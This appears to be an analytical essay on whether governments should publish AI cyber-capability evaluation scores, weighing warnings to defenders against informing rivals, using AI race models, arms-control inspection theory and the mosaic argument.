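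Officials were slower to speak. In August, Bloomberg reported that unnamed officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The report, carried by NDTV Profit as *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, says China's foreign ministry referred questions to other authorities. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted OpenAI model, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen described the models' capabilities but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

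In these accounts, none of the Chinese officials or companies cites the 3 of 10 attempts, the 16 hours or any other test result. Their concern about the model is well documented, but the effect of the published scores on Chinese decisions is not. Chinese intelligence agencies may well have studied the scores closely, and would have no reason to say so in public. They may also have already learned what they wanted to know from Anthropic's own announcement.

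### Arguments for publishing

The usual argument for publishing such results is that defenders need a warning. There is some evidence from Japan that official tests can help provide one. According to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), American and British evaluators confirmed in the week after Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was better at hacking than earlier models, and alarm in Japan grew. On 24 April, the finance minister met the heads of the central bank, the financial regulator, the stock exchange group and the largest banks. In May, the regulator reportedly asked financial institutions to act urgently. German banks also consulted the authorities, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. But Anthropic's announcement started the alarm, so nobody can say how much the evaluators' scores added to it.

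A government could warn defenders privately instead. Project Glasswing worked this way and reached more than 40 organisations, but it could not reach every hospital, small company and local authority with a weak network. UK AISI's result concerns those targets most. UK AISI addressed its advice to all organisations, and most of it was simple, such as installing security updates regularly and controlling who has access to what. A government could publish the same advice without a score, but people might find it easier to ignore.

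The timing of a score's publication matters because a restricted capability doesn't stay restricted. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when criminals can readily use it. UK AISI later found that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tests after four to seven months. If the buffer is about that long, a two-month delay in publishing a score would use up between 29% and 50% of it.

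It is hard to tell whether the warnings worked. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes intelligence allies warned in June that AI could dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. By September, Martin could point to record numbers of reported software flaws but no matching rise in attacks. Defenders may have repaired the flaws in time, or attackers may have been slower to adopt AI than the Five Eyes expected.

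Governments also give public accountability as a reason to publish scores. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that publication should increase transparency, improve public understanding and build trust. It does not discuss what foreign states might learn. Independent scores are particularly useful when a developer says that its product is too dangerous to release, because the claim is also good advertising. A confidential report to ministers or a parliamentary committee could also check the claim, but the public would then have to trust the government as well as the developer.

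### Arguments for withholding

The most serious argument against publishing is that a score proves a capability is possible. A laboratory that has never seen a model complete a long attack has to consider that current methods may not be good enough. A government report that a rival's model has completed one removes that doubt, even if it doesn't explain how.

An invented example shows when this would change a decision. A project costs 40 units and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If current methods can do the job at all, the laboratory has an 80% chance of making them work.

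| Belief that the goal is feasible | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 − 40 = −16 | Don't invest |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 − 40 = +24 | Invest |
| 100%, after the published result | 0.8 × 100 − 40 = +40 | Invest |

The published result changes the decision only for a laboratory that was sceptical before, since one that was already 80% sure would have invested anyway. By April 2026, a well-informed Chinese laboratory was probably closer to being sure than sceptical. Opus 4.6, which was on sale, already completed half the steps of the simulated attack on average, and Anthropic had described Mythos Preview's abilities before UK AISI published anything. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack. China would therefore have had proof of feasibility almost as quickly without the score.

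A published result can also show a rival where to spend its money. UK AISI's charts plot completed steps against tokens used, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the largest budget, 100 million tokens. The writer Drew Breunig inferred from this that whoever spends more on tokens will find more flaws (cited in Willison, 2026). UK AISI regards hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A rival that believes both claims would build a better general model, give it a larger token budget, and spend little on special training in hacking.

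That guidance comes from the curve and the explanation, not the score, so a government could publish only "3 of 10". That would hurt defenders, who also need to know that a richer attacker will get further than the test suggests.

The case for withholding scores is strongest while the model is still secret, because publishing a score then reveals that the model exists as well as what it can do. METR's rule of waiting until a model is public protects such secrets but gives less warning to everyone who would have to defend against the model. The leaked documents revealed Mythos Preview before METR published anything.

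## Theories of what rivals do with knowledge of each other's scores

A rival that learns how strong the other side's AI is might hurry, relax or carry on as before. Researchers use race models to study whether competitors take more risks when they know each other's strength, and theories of disclosure to study when a state gains by letting a rival see what it has. None of this work has been tested on evaluation scores. It deals with imaginary AI teams and with real missiles, warships and submarines, so anyone who applies it to scores has to guess at some of the steps.

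### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its speed is x − s, and the fastest team always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

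A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − h, where h stands for hostility. At h = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at h = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ, the other important parameter, is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer safety precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. For two teams, their formulas simplify to the ones below. A safety level above 1 counts as 1.

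| What the teams know | Winner's safety level | Average risk of disaster, if µ is at least 1 + h |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ / 2h | 0 |
| Only their own capability | x / (1 + h) | (1 + h)² / 3µ² |
| Both capabilities | (gap between them) / h | h/µ − h²/3µ² |

With h = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 0 when the teams know nothing, 1/3 (33%) when each knows its own capability, and 5/12 (42%) when both know everything.

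In the first case, neither team has a reason to reduce safety. A team that maintains full safety wins half the time, and its AI always works. If it cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins about 55% of the time, but its AI works in only nine cases out of ten, so it succeeds about 49% of the time.

A team that knows its own capability chooses less safety when it is weak, because it has less to lose. At a capability of 0.4 it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and at 1.8 it chooses 0.9. Most of the risk therefore comes from races in which both teams are weak.

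When both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower will overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, because at h = 1 losing is worth nothing to the follower. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. The follower could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

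Public knowledge makes some races safer and others much more dangerous.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.7 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 55% | 20% |

The average rises because close races are more common than races between two weak teams. With µ = 2, the gap between the teams is small enough to push the risk above 50% in 44% of races, while both teams are weak enough to push it that high in only 25%. If µ doubles to 4, the figures fall to 23% and 6%, so the relative difference grows as skill becomes more important.

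*Racing to the Precipice* says in its abstract that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities. This doesn't always follow from the paper's formulas, as the second row below shows.

| Teams | h | µ | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

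Public knowledge is the safer of the two when there is less hostility and less reward for skill. A follower fairly content with the leader's success needs less discouragement, so the leader can take more precautions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception later in the paper. With five teams and the same µ as in the first row, public knowledge hardly changes the risk, which is already high.

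### What changes when luck plays a part

In that race the faster team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption because research involves luck. They keep the rest of the set-up for two states, but give the slower one a chance:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−m(speed of A − speed of B))

The Rasch model uses the same curve for test items (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718). The new number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the result approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

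The effect is easiest to see when two states know they are exactly level. The equilibrium safety level is then 2/(m × h), capped at 1. The table uses h = 0.9.

| Decisiveness m | Chance that a lead of 0.2 wins the race | Safety level of two states known to be level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 |
| 6 | 77% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.11 |

At m = 2, cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning so little that neither state does it, even though both know how close the race is. At m = 20, a tiny lead almost decides who wins, and both states abandon most of their precautions.

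States that know only their own strength respond more slowly to a fall in m, because a weak state doesn't know whether its rival is close or far ahead and so keeps gambling. As luck becomes more important, public knowledge therefore goes from being the more dangerous condition to being the safer one. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with h = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, this change happens at m = 6.

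Secrecy may offer only a small advantage above that point. With the same values and no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5% whether knowledge is private or public. Secrecy offers more protection when µ is larger, but the simulation doesn't support a general rule that rivals should hide their strength from each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case in which the losing state's safety matters, since a state can cause a disaster while it is still testing. This raises the risk of disaster regardless of what the states know, because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and more of the harm from its rival's.

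They illustrate the theory with four cases from history.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is the most useful case for thinking about scores. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when the US government discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the American total was over 1,000. A trustworthy count of Soviet missiles in 1957 might have prevented some of this buildup.

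Four cases chosen to fit a two-by-two table can't confirm the theory. The space race, for example, also differed from South Africa's programme in prestige, cost and the number of people watching.

In other models from the same group of researchers, the size of the gap has different effects. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report from this line of work that a larger gap can raise the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies. *The IAEA Solution* studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap falls within certain limits. Two states that wanted such a pact would first need a fairly reliable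 estimate of the gap, and shared test results could help provide one.

### Applying the race models to scores

If these models describe the real world, the effect of a score depends on the gap it reveals. Published estimates of China's lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro include both two months and eight months. In a decisive race, it is more dangerous for both sides to believe the two-month figure, because it encourages the leader to cut corners and the follower to think it could still win. An independent score could calm such a race by showing a larger gap than people had assumed, much as an honest missile count might have done in 1957. It could also intensify the race by showing a smaller gap.

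Scores may also affect how decisive states believe a race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states probably see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress and feel certain about how to achieve it. They warn that exaggerated reports of rapid progress could therefore add to the risk. A long series of rising scores could have the same effect even if it gave no new information about who was ahead.

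These models fit published scores poorly in several ways. Both compare a state that knows nothing about its rival's capability with one that knows it exactly. A foreign analyst who has read the leaderboards is already between these extremes, and one more noisy score changes the analyst's estimate only slightly. Neither paper works out how risk changes as knowledge increases from one extreme to the other. Both also assume that the two sides have the same kind of information about each other, but American developers keep their best models closed while many Chinese developers release theirs.

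In these theoretical models, capability is a team's fixed ability to win a single race for one prize. A benchmark score, however, describes a finished AI model, and its developer may already be training a better one. The real race may also have no finish line, since companies have so far repeatedly overtaken each other without anyone winning for good.

A state also does not directly choose the safety level of private companies. A score could influence that choice through a company's managers, its investors or a government that relaxes its rules, and each might react differently. Another assumption in the models is that precautions slow a developer down. Some do, but work that makes an AI more reliable can also make it more useful.

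Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model whether a state would choose to disclose information, which is the decision that matters most here. They give each state its information at the start, so their model can be used to compare a secretive world with an open one but not to predict which a state would choose. They suggest disclosure as a topic for later research.

### Why looking closely can be a threat

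In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine disclosure as part of an agreement. They argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arms races are costly for both sides, because an agreement needs inspections, and inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to plan an attack.

Suppose one state promises not to build a weapon. If it cheats, it succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and the other side detects a failed attempt with probability τ. Leaving aside the discount for future payoffs, the state keeps its promise if

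[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the value that the agreement saves by preventing an arms race or a war, G is what the cheat would gain from the weapon, and k is what the cheat gives up by trying. The bracket is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because inspectors detect it or because the weapon succeeds and soon becomes obvious. If λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 9, so inspectors must detect cheating at least 39% of the time. If G is only 50, 11% is enough.

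This sets a minimum for openness. There is also a maximum, because an inspecting state that learns too much would rather use the knowledge than keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even when both states would be better off with one.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

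Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections because it feared they would show how few military supplies it had. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the superpowers solved the problem with a sensor at a Soviet factory. It could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

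An aggregate score reports what an AI model can do without showing how. If two states agreed not to deploy models above a certain level of hacking skill, a pass-or-fail result would show whether a model exceeded the limit and reveal few technical secrets. However, a poor score could expose a weakness that the state would prefer to hide.

The sensor's reading was also harder to fake than a score, because a factory can't easily make a large missile look like a small one. A state that ran its own tests could get a low score by giving the model a small token budget or poor instructions, or by testing a weaker model. To rule this out, the other side's testers would need access to the model, and perhaps to the data centre. The agreement would then need the kind of intrusive inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe, which might also reveal other information to the inspectors.

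The theory fits today's published scores less well. No treaty limits AI capability, so the results that UK AISI and CAISI publish are not used to check compliance with one. In Coe and Vaynman's cases, the dangerous information also helped an enemy attack, because it showed where a leader slept or how few shells a country had. An average score on hacking tasks doesn't give an attacker that kind of detail.

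One theory is that inspections harm a country less when its press is free and civilian companies own the relevant sites, because outsiders already know so much. By that reasoning, one more official score should harm the United States less than it would harm China, at least for models that the public can use. The argument is weaker for a secret model or a government laboratory.

### Showing strength or hiding it

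A state may also reveal a capability without any agreement, to impress a rival. Green and Long study this choice in *Conceal or Reveal?* for "clandestine capabilities". *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence*, from the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, defines these as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. A hidden asset gives the rival no reason to be impressed, but once the state reveals it, the rival may find a way to neutralise it.

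Green and Long argue that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated, presumably because losing one version then does less harm, and when the rival may not be able to counter it. They apply the argument to American methods of tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

Reviewing their work in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) objects that states don't face a simple choice between hiding and revealing. A navy could show that it can hit a ship at a certain distance while keeping the details of the missile secret. It would gain the political benefit of revealing and lose little of the military benefit of secrecy. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* makes a related case for choosing what to reveal, how and when, and its examples include the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft.

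An aggregate score comes close to what Holmes recommends, since it is a claim about performance without the technical data. Claude Mythos Preview also seems to meet Green and Long's two conditions. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack, so the United States did not depend on a single model. Chinese security companies could not use Mythos Preview to find the flaws in their own software, which left their ability to respond in doubt. The theory would predict disclosure, which is what happened.

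But this is weak support, because no state appears to have weighed the effect on China against the loss of a military advantage, which is the kind of decision Green and Long describe. Anthropic, which announced the model, had customers and investors to impress. UK AISI then published its results with advice for defenders.

The comparison also depends on what the secret is. A software flaw that nobody else knows about is a clandestine capability, since the software's owner can repair it as soon as they hear of it. A model's general skill at finding flaws is harder to neutralise, because a rival that learns of it can install updates faster and watch its networks more closely but can't repair a flaw it hasn't found. On this theory, a government has a good reason to hide the list of flaws and a much weaker one to hide the score.

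Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, in plain view. American ships stored missiles inside the hull and looked less formidable, although they were better. Tuning an AI for well-known benchmarks can similarly make it look more capable than it is, so a rival that relies on those benchmarks may misjudge which country has the better AI.

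### Which kinds of cooperation are safe

Rivals sometimes share safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues use this example to show that a state with a technological lead may gain by helping a rival, as long as it can explain the technology without revealing anything sensitive.

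"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" names three risks of working with a rival on AI safety in its abstract. The work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner opportunities to do harm, such as planting a hidden weakness in shared software. The body of the paper splits the first risk in two, because making everyone's AI more capable is a different problem from helping the rival catch up. The paper then assesses four areas of research.

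| Area | What rivals might do together | Main concerns | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims about AI models or computing power | Inspectors see other secrets, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agree on safety frameworks or the reporting of incidents | States bend the rules to suit themselves | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Share testing software or a computing centre | A partner misuses or tampers with it | More difficult |
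| Evaluations | Develop benchmarks and other tests, or run them jointly | Partners learn elicitation methods or facts about weapons | More difficult |

Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid the last two areas, only that they should choose carefully what to work on.

They think that sharing a test for false or biased content would give away little. Tests for skills related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are more sensitive because the tasks may contain knowledge that a state protects. The same can be true of hacking tests. Elicitation methods are risky to share because they also improve a model's performance. Even the simple instruction to think step by step raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products.

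The paper raises another problem, which would remain even if nobody leaked facts about weapons. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous skill can use a good test of that skill to measure progress. For example, a laboratory that could score each new version of its model on a reliable weapons test would know which changes had helped. Bucknall and colleagues mention that testers may be able to keep the tasks private inside a secure testing environment, but that alone wouldn't solve this problem if the laboratory could submit as many versions as it liked.

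Their analysis covers evaluation methods, not the publication of results. It can still help with scores, because most of the dangers they list come from the tasks, the elicitation methods or access to the model, none of which a single aggregate score provides. A rival can still learn from a weapons-test score what the other side's model can do, so a government would have to consider that risk separately.

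The paper, published in April 2025, covers official talks between the United States and China only through 2024. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they announced a new AI dialogue. That announcement is not an agreement to exchange test results, and common rules for testing and for reporting incidents would be an easier place to start, on Bucknall and colleagues' assessment.

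### Do harmless pieces add up to a secret?

A government might hesitate to publish scores because a rival could combine them with other information. According to the mosaic argument, which is familiar from disputes over official secrets, pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Coe and Vaynman touch on this idea when they warn that a state's voluntary reports "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information".

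The argument is strongest when the pieces of information are of different kinds. For example, the test date and cost per task for an unnamed score may each fit several models but together fit only one. Two offices might each release one of these details without noticing that the combination identifies the model.

Some pieces of information are almost useless to a rival until it has a second one. A rival can work out a single model's score from two overlapping averages, and a score combined with a count of chips can be evidence about the other side's methods.

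The official who approves a release doesn't know what the rival already has. A foreign intelligence service may hold satellite images, stolen documents or a former employee's notes, any of which could make an ordinary score more revealing. An official who guesses wrong can't take the score back. Officials who review each release separately could therefore approve every one and still reveal what they meant to keep secret.

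The reply is that many of the pieces are nearly the same piece. Benchmark scores overlap so much that a rival can often predict one from the others. If n scores each have an error of σ points as a measure of general strength, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, their average has an error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each score has a typical error of 8 points (σ = 8) and the errors have a correlation of 0.7 (ρ = 0.7), averaging ten scores reduces the error to 6.8 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 6.7. More scores would not bring it below that, because they all share the same faults. A rival that collects hundreds of similar scores therefore learns little more than it did from the first few.

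Both arguments are correct, but about different releases. The reply is a good answer to worries about publishing a tenth mathematics score for a model already on sale. It is a poor one for the first result on a new kind of test, or for a cost or date attached to an unnamed model, because the rival does not already have that information.

The mosaic argument is weak because anyone can use it against any release. Price lists, job advertisements and a data centre's power supply could all be part of a mosaic. A government that applied the argument consistently would publish nothing, while its companies went on publishing most of the same facts. To justify withholding a particular score, an official should be able to name the other pieces of the mosaic and what a rival could conclude from them.

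A government could also test the argument before publishing a score. It could give one group of analysts the public record and a second group the same record plus the new score, then ask both to estimate the strength of the model, its developer and the computing power behind it. If the two groups gave much the same answers, the score would probably be safe to release. The test would be more convincing if both groups also had the kind of secret material a rival is likely to have.
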